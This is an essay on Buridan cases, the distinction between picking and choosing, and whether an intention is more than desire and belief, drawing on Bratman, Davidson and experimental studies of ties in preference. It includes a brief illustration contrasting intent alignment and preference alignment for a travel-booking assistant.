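# Picking between equally preferred options: is intention more than belief and desire, and does an arbitrary pick bind an assistant?

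## Picking between balanced options, and two views of intention

A shopper wants one can of tomato soup and finds two on the shelf, of the same brand and size and equally easy to reach. The shopper takes the left one, and could explain wanting soup but could give no reason for choosing that can over the other. Philosophers call this a Buridan case, after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan. They have long used such cases to argue about free will and the limits of reason, and more recently about what an intention is and whether it is anything more than desire and belief.

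Ulatowski (2021), in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan’s Ass*, sets out the case in three conditions:

1. The agent can have only one of two options, x or y.
2. The agent prefers neither of them to the other.
3. The agent prefers having one of them, no matter which, to having neither.

Each condition rules out an easy answer. A shopper who could have both cans might take both, one who preferred the left-hand can would take it, and one who would be just as happy without soup could walk away. When all three conditions hold, the shopper has a good reason to take a can but no reason to choose one can over the other.

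Options are balanced when the agent wants them equally, even if the options differ. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, points out that a trace of extra matter in one can does not automatically make a shopper want it more. The philosopher Mark Balaguer reserves Buridan's name for choices between identical options, such as two cans of the same soup, and calls decisions "torn" when the options differ, such as a can of soup and a banana. Champagne considers the distinction unnecessary because all that matters is that the agent wants each option equally. The three conditions support this, since they mention preference but not likeness. Whether a person ever wants such different things exactly equally is a separate question. The options may instead be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either.

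### From Aristotle's hungry man to Buridan's ass

The argument is much older than Buridan and began in cosmology. In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle reports Anaximander's explanation of why the earth stays still. The earth sits at the centre and stands in the same relation to every point on the outer edge, so no direction suits it better than any other, and it cannot move in contrary directions at once. Aristotle thought this "ingenious but not true", and compared it to the story of a man who is as hungry as he is thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, and so must stay where he is. He objected that the same reasoning would also keep fire at the centre, but fire moves outward.

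Perini-Santos, in *Un supplément d'âne*, extracts the principle behind these stories. If some feature would explain why one thing has a certain property, and a second thing shares that feature, then, other things being equal, either both have the property or neither does. By this principle, the earth stays still because it cannot move in every direction at once. William of Ockham, a medieval philosopher who gave the will more independence than Buridan did, used the principle to separate natural causes from free agents. A natural cause equally related to several things of one kind acts on all of them or none, but a free agent can choose one of two equivalent options. A fire equally near two logs, for example, would heat both or neither. Al-Ghazali (c. 1056–1111), a theologian and philosopher of Sunni Islam, had already reached a similar view by imagining a man faced with two equally tempting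 dates. He concluded that anyone who studies how choice really works must admit a quality whose nature is "to differentiate between two similar things".

The ass that starves between two equal piles of hay appears nowhere in Buridan's writings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan*, the best explanation is that later critics invented it to mock his account of free choice. Buridan held that when the goodness of an option is uncertain, the will can put off the decision and send it back for further thought. The critics found it absurd that freedom could consist in doing nothing, and used a donkey that puts off its choice until it dies to illustrate the objection. Nicholas Rescher's survey "Choice without Preference" (1959–60) covers the history, and Perini-Santos counts it among the most complete treatments of the problem.

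### Picking and choosing

Supermarket shoppers with no preference among several cans still take one. For a long time philosophy had no settled word for this. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called it "picking" in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). By their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, a person chooses when differences in preference determine which alternative they take, and picks when they take one even though their preferences are symmetrical.

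Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* (1984/85) uses a bowl of candies to explain the need for the word "picking". Someone offers you the bowl. The candies look identical, you may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. Choosing means choosing for a reason, which presupposes a preference. You have no preference among the candies, so you cannot rationally choose one. Leibniz drew the same conclusion about things that are "absolutely indifferent". People take candies from bowls all the time, so this conclusion would be alarming if "choice" were the only word for what they do. With "picking" available, it means only that taking a candy is not an act of choice.

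Picking is common. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser used supermarket shelves as their main example, and Sunstein adds online shopping and even the voting booth. Sunstein also thinks that picking has advantages, since it is easier and simpler than choosing, and that government officials sometimes do well to pick.

Picks can have high stakes. Ullmann-Margalit proposes that ordinary decision theory fits middle-sized decisions but has trouble with big and small ones. Big decisions transform a person's life and cannot be taken back. Picks are small decisions, but "small" here refers to the symmetry of the preferences, not the stakes. A parachutist who takes one of two equally well-packed parachutes is picking, and strongly prefers either one to neither (condition 3).

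Jon Elster, a theorist of rational choice, suggested that some value-neutral feature of the situation, such as the way one option catches the eye, may lead a person to pick it. Champagne objects that adding such a cause turns the pick back into a choice, and prefers to say that people have a separate power to pick. The objection fails on the 1977 definition. Suppose sunlight falls on the left-hand can and the shopper's hand goes there. The light may well have caused the selection, but if the shopper wants that can no more than before, no difference in preference caused it, and the shopper has still picked.

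Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes causes from reasons. All human behaviour has causes, and most of the time those causes are reasons. But sometimes the reasons known to the agent do not single out an option, and the agent must decide in another way. Stone counts picking as one such way, alongside randomizing, deferring and judging. A pick can therefore still have causes, and one can study picking without first settling the question of free will.

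*The Act of Choice* defines choice differently from Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser. It describes choice as an action that the agent's prior beliefs and desires do not determine, and says people need it because they often cannot judge what is best. It still separates choice from random picking, because people often use certain abilities when they choose. Some of these choices might count as picks under the 1977 definition, since it is not obvious that a difference in preference determines them.

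Champagne is right that the shopper's indifference does not explain the choice of the left-hand can. Indifference may describe the shopper's state before reaching for a can, but it applies equally to both cans. The shopper settled on the left-hand can at some point between being indifferent and holding it. The dispute about intention is about what this settling consists in.

### Belief, desire and intention

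Someone choosing a soup settles on it and takes it in the same second, so the settling is harder to see than it is in a plan. Suppose Maya wants to visit her sister on Saturday and believes the 9:40 train will get her there by noon. On Monday she settles on taking that train. She then stops looking at bus times, asks her sister to meet her at the station and turns down an invitation to lunch in town.

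Maya's wanting to see her sister is a desire, and her thinking that the train arrives by noon is a belief. An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, and it guides later planning and action. Maya has intended to take the 9:40 since Monday. Desires are less constrained than intentions. Maya can want both the lunch and the visit while knowing that she cannot have both, but it would be a mistake for her to intend both.

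So far this describes what an intention does. Philosophers disagree about what it is made of.

On the desire-belief account, an intention is just a set of suitably related desires and beliefs. For example, Maya's intention to take the 9:40 might consist of wanting to take it more than she wants to do anything else that morning, and believing that she will.

On the distinct-state view, an intention is a separate mental state, not a combination of desires and beliefs. Maya's desires and beliefs led her to settle on the train, but a complete list of them would leave out the fact that she has settled.

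Ulatowski compares the American philosophers Donald Davidson and Michael Bratman, who are near opposite ends of this debate. Davidson explained intentional action by pairing a desire with a belief, and tried to explain intentions about the future in similar terms. On this approach, to intend something is to judge that an action of that kind is desirable, given everything one now knows and believes. Davidson likened such an intention to "an interim report", which the agent has no general reason to act on if the view behind it turns out to be wrong. His view is close to the desire-belief account but not a pure case of it, since judging something desirable is not quite the same as desiring it. Bratman holds the distinct-state view, on which a desire merely influences what a person does, whereas an intention controls it, other things being equal. He thinks people form intentions about the future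 because these fit into larger plans, which coordinate what they do over time.

Maya's trip, as described, does not decide between the two views. She preferred the 9:40 to every other option, and when an intention always accompanies the strongest desire, a sceptic can say that the two are the same thing. Suppose instead that the 9:40 and the 10:10 would both do, and Maya likes them equally. She can take only one, and she would much rather do that than stay at home. On Monday she settles on the 9:40. She now intends to take the 9:40 and not the 10:10, although her desires favoured neither. Bratman uses cases like this in two different arguments that an intention cannot consist in desires and beliefs. Defenders of the desire-belief account have answers, some of which depend on what Maya comes to believe about her Saturday once she has picked.

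Ulatowski argues, against Bratman, that settling in advance on one of two equally desirable options does not show that it was the correct option, so appealing to plans avoids the problem of Buridan's ass without solving it. This objection is fair if the problem is to say which train Maya should take. But the second condition of the case guarantees that she considers neither train better, so a theory of intention can't be faulted for failing to identify a better one. We can still ask the theory to explain Maya's state on Tuesday, when she has settled on a train, which she had not done on Sunday.

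### Two aims for an assistant

Suppose now that Maya hands her travel arrangements to an AI assistant. She is then the assistant's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The designers of such a system might aim for at least two things. One is *intent alignment*, in which an AI system tries to do what its principal intends or wants it to do. Another is *preference alignment*, in which an AI system acts so as to satisfy its principal's preferences, where a preference means wanting one thing more than another.

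The phrase "intends or wants" does not address the question that divides Davidson and Bratman. If the desire-belief account is true, Maya's intentions consist of her preferences and beliefs. For an assistant that accurately understands her beliefs, serving what she intends and serving what she wants may then be the same aim. If intention is a distinct state, an assistant could know all of Maya's preferences and still not know what she intends.

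The word "may" matters, because on either view false beliefs can make the two aims require different actions. Suppose the 9:40 does not stop at her sister's town on Saturdays and Maya has not noticed. A ticket on the 10:10 would serve her preferences, while a ticket on the 9:40 would serve her intention to take that train. Telling her about the timetable would serve her larger intention, which is to visit her sister. It is hard to learn much about intention from a case like this, since her mistake about the train could account for the whole difference.

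A Buridan case involves no such mistake. Both trains stop in the right town, Maya knows this, and she likes them equally. She has picked the 9:40 and asked the assistant to book it, but she has not yet told her sister or arranged anything else around it. The assistant books the 10:10. If she still likes the two trains equally after picking, the 10:10 satisfies her preferences about the journey exactly as well as the 9:40 would have, but she did not intend to take it.

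## When two options are really balanced

Maya's two trains are a useful example only if she really likes them equally. People can be wrong about such things, and "I don't mind which" can mean more than one thing. Suppose Omar has two job offers, one teaching at a school in his home town and the other on a research ship, and he says that he prefers neither. Four different conditions could explain his answer:

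- He is indifferent, valuing the two jobs exactly equally.
- The jobs are incommensurable for him: neither is better, and they are not equal either.
- He prefers one of the jobs but does not yet know which.
- He likes one of the jobs slightly more, but by too little to notice.

If Omar is indifferent or the jobs are incommensurable, he has no preference. In the other two conditions, he has a preference but cannot report it.

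The standard examples of incommensurable options involve very different goods. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, mention Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose during the Second World War between joining the French resistance in England and staying in France to care for his elderly mother. They point out that no expert could have told him whether duty to one's country outweighs duty to one's mother, so his problem was not a lack of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that such options cannot be compared at all, others that they stand in some further relation besides better, worse and equal, and others that it is indeterminate which of those three relations holds. On all of these views, the student could not have found the better option by thinking harder.

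Omar might be able to work out which option he wants more. *Verdictive Organization of Desire* starts from the experience of not knowing what one wants, whether for two years after college or for a minute in a record shop, and treats "what do I want most?" as a real question about which desire is strongest. It also argues that a person's answer can partly determine what they want most, and so make itself true. If Omar concludes after a week that he wants the ship, he may have discovered a preference or formed one in reaching that conclusion.

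Differences too small to notice can add up to a strong preference. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, recount an example from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. A long row of coffee cups starts with one that has no sugar, and each cup after it has one gram more than the one before. A drinker may be unable to tell any cup from its neighbour and yet strongly prefer one end of the row to the other. Exact indifference cannot add up this way, because if the drinker valued every cup exactly as much as the next, the first and last cups would have equal value too.

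### Adding a dollar

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for incommensurability in 1986. As Andersson and Herlitz report it, two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than only one of them. The easiest way to find one is to improve one of the original two a little.

Suppose the school adds one dollar to Omar's salary. He prefers this offer to the school's original one. If he valued the original offer exactly as much as the ship, he must now prefer the school to the ship. If the extra dollar leaves him as undecided as before, the jobs were not exactly equal. The options facing Sartre's student were not equal either, because a slightly shorter journey to England would not have settled his question.

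The dollar has to be added to each job in turn, because if Omar takes the school once it pays a dollar more, he may have preferred the school all along. Let *d* be the number of dollars by which he values the school above the ship, negative if he values the ship more. Adding a dollar to the school makes it the better offer if *d* is greater than −1, and adding a dollar to the ship makes the ship the better offer if *d* is less than 1. If Omar chooses whichever job got the dollar both times, *d* is between −1 and 1. It may not be exactly zero, but repeating the test with a smaller bonus would narrow the range.

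The conclusion is less clear when the dollar makes no difference. The options may be incommensurable, but Omar may also have a preference worth thousands of dollars that he has not yet recognised, or he may be unable to feel the difference a dollar makes. A larger bonus can rule out the last explanation. If Omar cannot notice differences worth $50 or less, either job might be ahead by up to $50 before the bonus without his knowing. A bonus of more than $100 will then always produce a preference he can notice, because even a job that started $50 behind will end up more than $50 ahead. If he is still undecided when the school offers another $2,000, and also when the ship offers it instead, an inability to notice small differences does not explain his indecision.

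Telling incommensurability from ignorance takes time more than money. Someone who doesn't know their own preference can sometimes find it by reflecting, and there is some evidence that people do. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and colleagues found signs that people who had to choose from every menu learned their own preferences during the experiment, without new information. But if *Verdictive Organization of Desire* is right, a firm answer at the end does not show that the person had a preference at the start.

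### Hunches, urges and coin tosses

People sometimes settle a tie between two options without picking. *The Concept of Picking* (Stone, 2011) distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch, acting on a brute desire, and using a formal lottery such as a coin toss.

A shopper who takes the left-hand can because of a feeling that it is fresher is acting on a hunch. The shopper may be unable to defend the feeling, but it is still about which can is better. If it makes the shopper want that can more, the second condition of a Buridan case fails.

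A shopper with a passing urge feels drawn to the left-hand can for a moment and takes it, without thinking it is better. There may be no reason for the urge, but while it lasts the shopper wants that can more than the other. By Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's definition this is choosing, because a difference in preference determined the result. It looks exactly like picking from the outside, and even the shopper may not be able to tell which it was afterwards.

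When the shopper tosses a coin, the coin makes the selection. If Omar values each job at *v*, a fair toss between them is worth ½*v* + ½*v* = *v*, so he loses nothing by tossing. If he values the ship more, the toss is worth less to him than the ship. *Why Be Random?* describes the familiar Bayesian view that it is rational to leave a decision to a coin only when the options look equally attractive. It adds that a number of authors see Buridan cases as a positive reason to want a randomizing device. The calculation doesn't support that, since a toss is worth no more than a pick, but a coin could still help someone who finds picking difficult.

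Tossing a coin still involves picking, since somebody has to decide which job is heads, and there is usually no reason for that choice either. Once the coin lands, Omar's agreement to go by the result gives him a new consideration. If it comes up "school" and he is disappointed, he has learned that the jobs were not tied.

### Does every action reveal a preference?

Some economists deny that anyone ever chooses between options they prefer equally. One was Murray Rothbard of the Austrian school, which derives economics from the logic of purposeful action. He wrote that "indifference can never be demonstrated by action", because every action is a choice and every choice shows a preference. On his view, a person who was truly indifferent between two things could not choose between them. If this is correct, the shopper preferred the left-hand can, there are no Buridan cases, and any argument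 about intention that starts from them fails.

*Choice and Indifference* (2010) replies that an action shows less than Rothbard thought. When a shopper takes the left-hand can, this shows only that the shopper considers it no worse than the other. The shopper may prefer it or be indifferent between the two.

The article illustrates the point with an example from the Austrian economists' own debate. A mother sees her sons Peter and Paul drowning and can reach only one. She loves them equally, and would much rather save either than lose both. She saves Peter. Rothbard's followers are right that indifference cannot explain an action, but the mother acts because she prefers saving one son to saving none, and she can only do that by saving a particular son. On Rothbard's view, whatever she does must be strictly better in her eyes than every alternative. No action can meet that standard here, because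 she doesn't consider saving either son better than saving the other.

Rothbard's defenders have tried two replies. Walter Block accepts that things can be equal until the moment of choice, but holds that choosing creates a preference. On his account, a seller values a hundred identical pounds of butter equally until giving one up, and then values that one less than the rest. *Choice and Indifference* objects that the butter's usefulness to the seller has not changed. Hans-Hermann Hoppe denies that saving one son and saving the other were different choices. In his description, the mother chose to save a son, with no mention of which one.

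Hoppe's answer fits a shopper who reaches for a can without looking, but it fits a plan less well. If Maya sets her alarm for the 9:40 and asks her sister to meet that train, the particular train is part of what she intends, even though she liked the 10:10 just as much. Block's answer threatens arguments from Buridan cases more, because the new intention could consist of a preference that appears at the moment of picking. But supporting his answer would require some sign of that preference other than the pick itself.

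Rothbard was right that a single action cannot show that two options were tied. *Choice and Indifference* accepts this and says that both indifference and strict preference have to be inferred from what the person would have done in other circumstances.

### How economists look for ties

In *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, Danan (2006) works out what those other circumstances should be. Danan uses "indifferent selection" to mean that a person is indifferent between two options but observers only ever see them take one. Selecting at random might reveal the person's indifference, but Danan asks why they could not take the same option every time.

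The statistician L. J. Savage suggested a solution in 1954, which was to test for a tie with a small sum of money. If a person is indifferent, any bonus on either option, however small, should make them take that option. If they strictly prefer one, a small enough bonus on the other should leave their choice unchanged. Danan proved that an observer can work out a person's preferences uniquely from their behaviour, assuming that people always take an option they strictly prefer, that tiny changes to an option do not cause jumps in how much they value it, and that some slight change would always improve it. A tie then appears as a discontinuity in choice. Suppose Omar takes the school at equal pay but switches to the ship for any extra pay, even a fraction of a cent. A tie would explain why his choice changes when the offers have barely changed.

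The method works less well if the jobs are incommensurable. An extra cent for the ship would then not make Omar prefer it, and he might keep choosing the school out of habit. To an observer, he would seem to prefer the school.

Another approach is to let people choose more than one option. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, gives an example of a vote that can go wrong when they can't. Anna wants her community to plant trees rather than build a playground, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each person can name only one project, Basel and Cora may both name the playground, which then wins by two votes to one although nobody prefers it. If they can name both projects, the trees win.

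Gerasimou's experiment gave 273 people 50 menus, each offering two, three or four pairs of £10 gift cards. Participants could select as many pairs as they liked. About half of them had to select at least one pair from every menu, and the rest could also put off the decision at a small cost. At the end, one menu drawn at random determined what each person received. In the group that had to select, the payments worked like this:

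1. A person who had selected everything on that menu received one of the pairs at random and kept a cash payment of £2.40.
2. A person who had selected only some of the pairs now took one pair from the menu. They kept the £2.40 if they had selected that pair earlier, and received only £1.20 if they had not.

Selecting everything was therefore safe for people who were indifferent, but anyone who liked some pairs better than others risked receiving one they liked less.

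When a menu had only two pairs, people who could not postpone the decision selected both 16% of the time. Those who could postpone selected both 14% of the time and postponed 12% of the time. Across all menus, people selected everything a little more often when they could not postpone (8.5% versus 6.9%). Gerasimou suggests that some people who cannot put off a hard decision select everything instead, so selecting both pairs does not always mean liking them equally.

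To separate ties from indecision, Gerasimou compared each person's answers with three possible patterns. In the first, people rank all the gift-card options, with ties allowed, and select everything at the top. In the second, they cannot rank some options against each other, and they select whatever nothing else beats. In the third, they select only options that are at least as good as everything else on the menu, and postpone if there are none. People who follow this third pattern select both options when they are tied and postpone when they cannot compare them. When people never postpone, Raz's method can separate a tie from indecision by adding a third option. If it beats one of the original two but not the other, those two were not equal.

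In the summary published with the data, Gerasimou (2026) reports that around 55% of participants fitted one of these patterns well, meaning that no more than about five of their 50 decisions departed from it. A complete ranking was the best fit for 33% of participants, and an incomplete one for 22%. Simulated participants who answered at random always departed from the patterns in at least about 14 decisions. Roughly four in five of the participants who fitted well had at least one tie in their best-fitting preferences. Of the 37 people who best fitted the pattern of postponing when no pair was at least as good as all the others, 30 also had ties, so the same person can find some options equal and others impossible to compare.

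These are good grounds for thinking that ties exist, but they don't show much about how common ties are elsewhere. All the gift cards had the same face value, which makes ties more likely than between two jobs, for example. The method can also miss ties, because an indifferent person loses nothing by selecting one pair and later sticking to it. Some of the apparent indecision may also have been ignorance. Among the 74 people who could postpone and whose choices were well explained, 17 looked indecisive in the first half of the experiment and had a complete ranking in the second, while 8 changed in the opposite direction.

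People are also inconsistent about saying that they have no preference. Duffy and Smith showed 113 people pairs of lines and paid them more for selecting a longer one. The participants knew that one line in each pair was always longer. In the hardest pair, the lines differed by a single pixel, worth about 33 cents. When people had to select a line from that pair, they chose the longer one 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing. When they could instead let a computer toss a coin, they did so in only 105 of 565 trials with that pair, and just one person did so all five times. The participants wanted the longer line, so the study is evidence about differences too small to see, not about ties in desire. Still, most people who could not tell the options apart chose one anyway, and an observer could easily mistake that for a preference.

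Asking for a random result is not reliable evidence of a tie. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to find out why people sometimes choose a mixture of two options over either one alone. The main explanation was random variation in people's choices from one occasion to the next, and incomplete preferences explained only a small share. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) study a related question by showing people the same menus of lotteries repeatedly. A person who chooses different lotteries on different occasions may be making mistakes that practice will correct, or may have been indifferent throughout.

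### What makes a pick evidence about intention

A pick counts against the desire-belief account only if the agent's desires and beliefs did not already favour the option picked. This rules out cases involving hidden preferences or differences too small to notice, because a defender of the account can say that the unnoticed preference produced the intention. It also rules out picks based on hunches or urges. A coin toss may not qualify either, since someone may follow it out of a desire to abide by the result.

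Indifference and incommensurability both leave the agent without a preference, but they differ as evidence that intention is more than belief and desire. If Maya likes her two trains exactly equally, the slightest increase in her desire for the 9:40 makes her prefer it, so someone could argue that a small fluctuation in desire explains her pick. If Omar's jobs are incommensurable, a slightly stronger desire for the ship still leaves him without a preference, yet he can settle on it. His pick is therefore harder to explain by fluctuating desires. Incommensurability is also harder to verify, though, because someone who stays undecided whenever one option is slightly improved may not know what they want.

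The agent must also settle on one particular option some time before acting. If a shopper intended only to take some can of soup, and happened to reach for the left one, there is no intention about the left-hand can to explain. Maya's case is a good example if a one-cent discount on either ticket would have decided her choice on Monday, she wasn't moved by a sudden desire for an early start, and by Monday evening she intended to take the 9:40 rather than whichever train she happened to catch.

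## The argument from a pick to a distinct state of intention

Michael Bratman's best-known example of a pick is a drive to San Francisco, which Tolvanen (2019) retells in *Intentions in tension* from Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. A driver has equally good reasons to take route 101 or route 280, and settles on 101. That route requires a right turn at Page Mill Road, so the driver turns right there without comparing the routes again.

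In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) observes that people often settle on plans in advance, sometimes choosing one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. The plan then guides what they do later in ways that ordinary desires and beliefs do not. He argues that this is hard to explain if an intention is nothing but desires and beliefs, and concludes that intentions are "distinctive states of mind".

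### The premises

Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. Before the pick, the driver's desires and beliefs favour the two routes equally.
2. After the pick, they still favour the two routes equally.
3. After the pick, the driver intends to take 101 and does not intend to take 280.
4. If intentions consisted of desires and beliefs, the driver could intend one route and not the other only if the driver's desires or beliefs about the two routes differed.
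5. So intentions do not consist of desires and beliefs.

Premise 1 is true by stipulation, since it describes a Buridan case. Premise 4 is a general point about wholes and parts. For example, two piles of coins can't differ in value unless they contain different coins.

Bratman uses similar reasoning in an example he gives for another purpose. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and each game has a target to hit. Hitting either target earns a reward, but the games are linked so that it is impossible to hit both, and the player knows this. Each target is difficult, so it makes sense to try for both. The player tries equally hard for each target and is equally doubtful about each, so a player who intends to hit target 1 must also intend to hit target 2. But it would be irrational to intend to hit both while knowing that this is impossible, and the player is not irrational.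 The player therefore does not have both intentions and, by symmetry, has neither. The driver's reasons are just as evenly balanced, yet the driver does intend to take 101 in particular.

Premise 2 is the weak point, because it is about which route the driver's desires and beliefs *favour*, while premise 4 is about any difference in them. After settling on 101, the driver probably believes "I'll be on 101 this afternoon" and has no such belief about 280. This belief concerns only one of the routes, but it doesn't favour 101, because it has nothing to do with traffic or scenery. For the argument to work, premise 2 must rule out every difference in desire or belief that could make up the intention, including differences that give the driver no reason to prefer 101.

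The argument depends mostly on this stronger version of premise 2. The definition of a Buridan case does not guarantee it, because it describes the agent before the pick. Defenders of the desire-belief account, such as Michael Ridge and Sinhababu in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013), can accept that the driver began with a tie and look for something that changed when the driver settled.

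### How the driver forms the intention

One version of the argument concerns how the driver can come to intend to take 101. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, describes two desire-belief accounts of intention. On Robert Audi's account, people intend to do something when they believe they are likely to do it and want to do it more than anything else. The driver doesn't want to take 101 more than 280, so on this account the driver doesn't intend to take 101 and can't come to intend it without first wanting it more.

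Bratman used an example about two bookshops, reported by Ulatowski, to show why changing "more than" to "at least as much as" would not fix this. A person finds the shops equally attractive and can visit only one. If intending to visit a shop means finding it at least as desirable as the other, the person intends to visit both, and if it means finding it more desirable, the person intends to visit neither. But someone who has settled on one shop intends to visit only that one. Bratman was objecting to Davidson's view that intending an action is judging it best.

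Intending both is a problem because rational intentions should combine. If someone can rationally intend to visit one shop and, at the same time, rationally intend to visit the other, it should be possible and rational for them to intend to visit both. Here it isn't, because they know they can only go to one.

The dilemma is less damaging to an account that also includes a belief about what one will do. Suppose that to intend to take 101 is to want to take it at least as much as any alternative and to believe that one will take it. The driver then intends to take 101 and not 280, because the driver has that belief only about 101. On Wayne Davis's account, which Mintoff also describes, people intend to do something when they believe their desire to do it will lead them to do it. But the driver's desire to take 280 is equally strong, and before the pick the driver has no more evidence for expecting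 to take one road than the other. These accounts therefore have to explain how the driver comes to believe that they will take 101.

### Why selecting an option proves little

One could argue more simply that, since the driver's desires and beliefs were balanced, some further mental state, the intention, must have led the driver to select 101.

A simple program shows the problem with this argument. Suppose a navigation program calculates that two routes will each take 52 minutes. Its rule is to return the fastest route or, if there is a tie, whichever comes first in its list. Route 101 comes first, so the program selects it, even though the two times are still equal. The order of the list and the rule for ties fully explain the result, so we don't need to suppose that the program has an intention. Similarly, a driver might pick 101 because it was the first number that came to mind. A selection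 between balanced options shows that something other than the balance of reasons settled it, but this could be a momentary cause that leaves no lasting state.

Bratman's argument depends on what happens when people settle something now in order to do it later, and he doesn't use the simpler argument. In *Moore on Intention and Volition*, he allows that a desire-belief account may be enough for agents that act with a purpose but do not plan, perhaps including cats. A cat that walks to one of two equally full bowls has selected a bowl, but we needn't suppose it had an intention about that bowl. People also act without planning, as when someone reaches up to catch an unexpected ball. The catch is voluntary, but Bratman thinks it may be a strain to attribute a separate intention to the person.

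Suppose someone reverses the order of the list while the car is on its way to Page Mill Road. If the program calculates the best route again at the junction, it will return 280 and the car will not turn right. If it saved "101" at the start of the journey and looks up the saved route at each junction, the car will still turn right. The saved route is a state of the program separate from its estimates of how good the routes are, and it affects what the car does. Returning the first of two equal results does not involve such a state.

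### How the intention guides the turn

The other version of the argument is about the time after the pick, when the driver is more like the program that saved its answer. Suppose the driver's intention consisted only of the reasons for taking 101. At Page Mill Road these reasons are still no stronger than the reasons for taking 280, so comparing the routes again would not settle whether to turn right. Tolvanen adds that even a driver who had somehow made the reasons for 101 stronger could compare them with the reasons for 280 again at the junction. People don't normally do this. The driver turns right because the plan is to take 101 and that is the way to it.

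As Mintoff summarises Bratman's view, an intention has three roles. It controls what a person does when the time comes, if it has lasted until then and nothing interferes. It tends to persist without reconsideration, although new information can lead the person to think again. People also reason from it to further intentions and reject plans that conflict with it. The driver's intention to take 101 has all three roles. For example, the driver has to work out where to turn for 101 only after picking it.

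Bratman illustrates the point about reasoning with a trip of his own. He plans to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He rules out an afternoon limousine because he already plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. He could take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he compares these for speed, convenience and cost. His desires and beliefs help him decide between the cab and the bus, but his earlier intentions determined which options he compared.

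An arbitrary pick can shape later decisions in the same way. If the driver wants to stop for lunch, it is now worth comparing the restaurants along 101 but not the ones along 280. The driver still likes the two roads equally, so a preference for 101 can't explain the difference.

According to Bratman, people don't keep reopening such questions because they have limited time and attention, and because plans would be of little use for coordination if people constantly reconsidered them.

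Ulatowski objects with the example of Colleen, who plans to take a bottle of Pepsi from the left-hand of two rows in a shop's refrigerator. When she arrives there are three rows, and it is unclear whether her plan applies to the leftmost one. Bratman would let her drop the plan and make another. Ulatowski replies that if she can abandon a plan at the moment of action, there was no point in making it. This seems too strong, because the third row is new information, and a plan can be useful if it holds on most days and can be dropped when something unexpected happens. A driver who hears about an accident on 101 can switch to 280 without having wasted the earlier decision. But the example shows that some picks made in advance serve little purpose. Nothing else in Colleen's day depends on which row her bottle comes from, so she could just as well have picked a row at the shop.

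Could the driver's earlier pick affect the turn only by way of desires and beliefs? Mintoff quotes three ways this might happen, which Bratman considered but did not endorse:

- The driver may want to stick to decisions, or to have a reputation for doing so.
- The driver may treat the earlier intention as evidence of what will happen, and so take it for granted that the car will go by 101.
- The driver may treat the earlier intention as evidence that the balance of reasons favours 101.

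A driver who remembers the tie can't use the pick as evidence that 101 is better. A desire to be steadfast could lead the driver to take 101 at the junction, but people who don't care about being steadfast also pick routes and follow them. A desire-belief theorist has a more promising explanation in the driver's belief that the car will go by 101. Someone who takes this for granted will look out for Page Mill Road and won't consider restaurants on 280. We could likewise describe the route saved in the navigation program as a prediction of where the car will go. The follow-through version of the argument is therefore strong against accounts on which an intention is just a strong desire, and weaker against accounts that explain intention partly by beliefs about one's own future actions.

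### Could picking create a preference?

Another way to deny the stronger premise 2 is to hold that the driver comes to prefer 101 when settling on it. On accounts of this kind, deciding between equally good options involves coming to prefer one of them or to judge it preferable. Mintoff (2001), in *Buridan’s Ass and Reducible Intentions*, argues that such accounts cannot explain how people rationally form intentions in Buridan cases, or how they rationally reason from them afterwards. In his view, anyone who accepts such an account must give up long-standing principles about how judgement relates to evidence, reconsideration to new information, and preference to judgements of what is preferable. He adds that some versions attribute overly complex motives to people.

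If intending to take 101 means judging it to be the better route, the driver needs evidence that it is better, and there is none. *The Beliefs and Intentions of Buridan's Ass* (Dellsén and Sharadin, 2017) describes a hungry ass that knows one of two bundles of hay is bigger but has no idea which. Most philosophers think the ass could rationally walk to the left-hand bundle but could not rationally believe that it is the bigger one. The driver has even less basis for such a belief, having already concluded that the routes are equally good. If picking required this judgement, a driver who had assessed the routes correctly would have to misjudge them to set off.

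The principle about reconsideration causes trouble both at the moment of picking and later. People normally need new information to reasonably change their minds about which of two things is better. A driver who went from "the routes are equal" to "101 is better" just by picking would have changed a verdict without learning anything. Suppose the driver then reconsiders at Page Mill Road, still with no new information, and correctly finds the routes equal. If the intention was a judgement that 101 is better, it has disappeared. On the distinct-state view, the driver can think "they're still equally good, and I'm taking 101" without conflict.

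A desire-belief theorist could avoid both problems by treating the intention as a preference that involves no judgement. The driver would then prefer 101 while judging it no better than 280, which breaks the principle that a rational person's preferences match their judgements about what is preferable. This objection is less convincing than the other two. Someone can prefer one of two flavours of ice cream without judging it better and without seeming irrational. Preferring what one judges to be worse is more clearly irrational, but the driver doesn't do that.

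The charge of complex motives fits accounts that explain what changed by adding further desires, such as a desire to carry out whatever one has decided or, in Ridge's account, a desire not to deliberate any more. People sometimes have these desires, but a child can pick a sweet from a bowl without wanting anything about their own decisions.

Mintoff's argument is therefore strongest against accounts on which settling on an option means judging it better. It is harder to rule out by argument alone that picking creates a new preference, but Savage's method of adding a small bonus suggests a test. Suppose the driver has picked 101, reconsiders the choice, and learns that 280 would now be one cent cheaper. A driver who is still indifferent should switch, while one whose pick created a preference might not. The test works only if the driver actually reconsiders, because someone just sticking to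 the plan would also ignore the cent.

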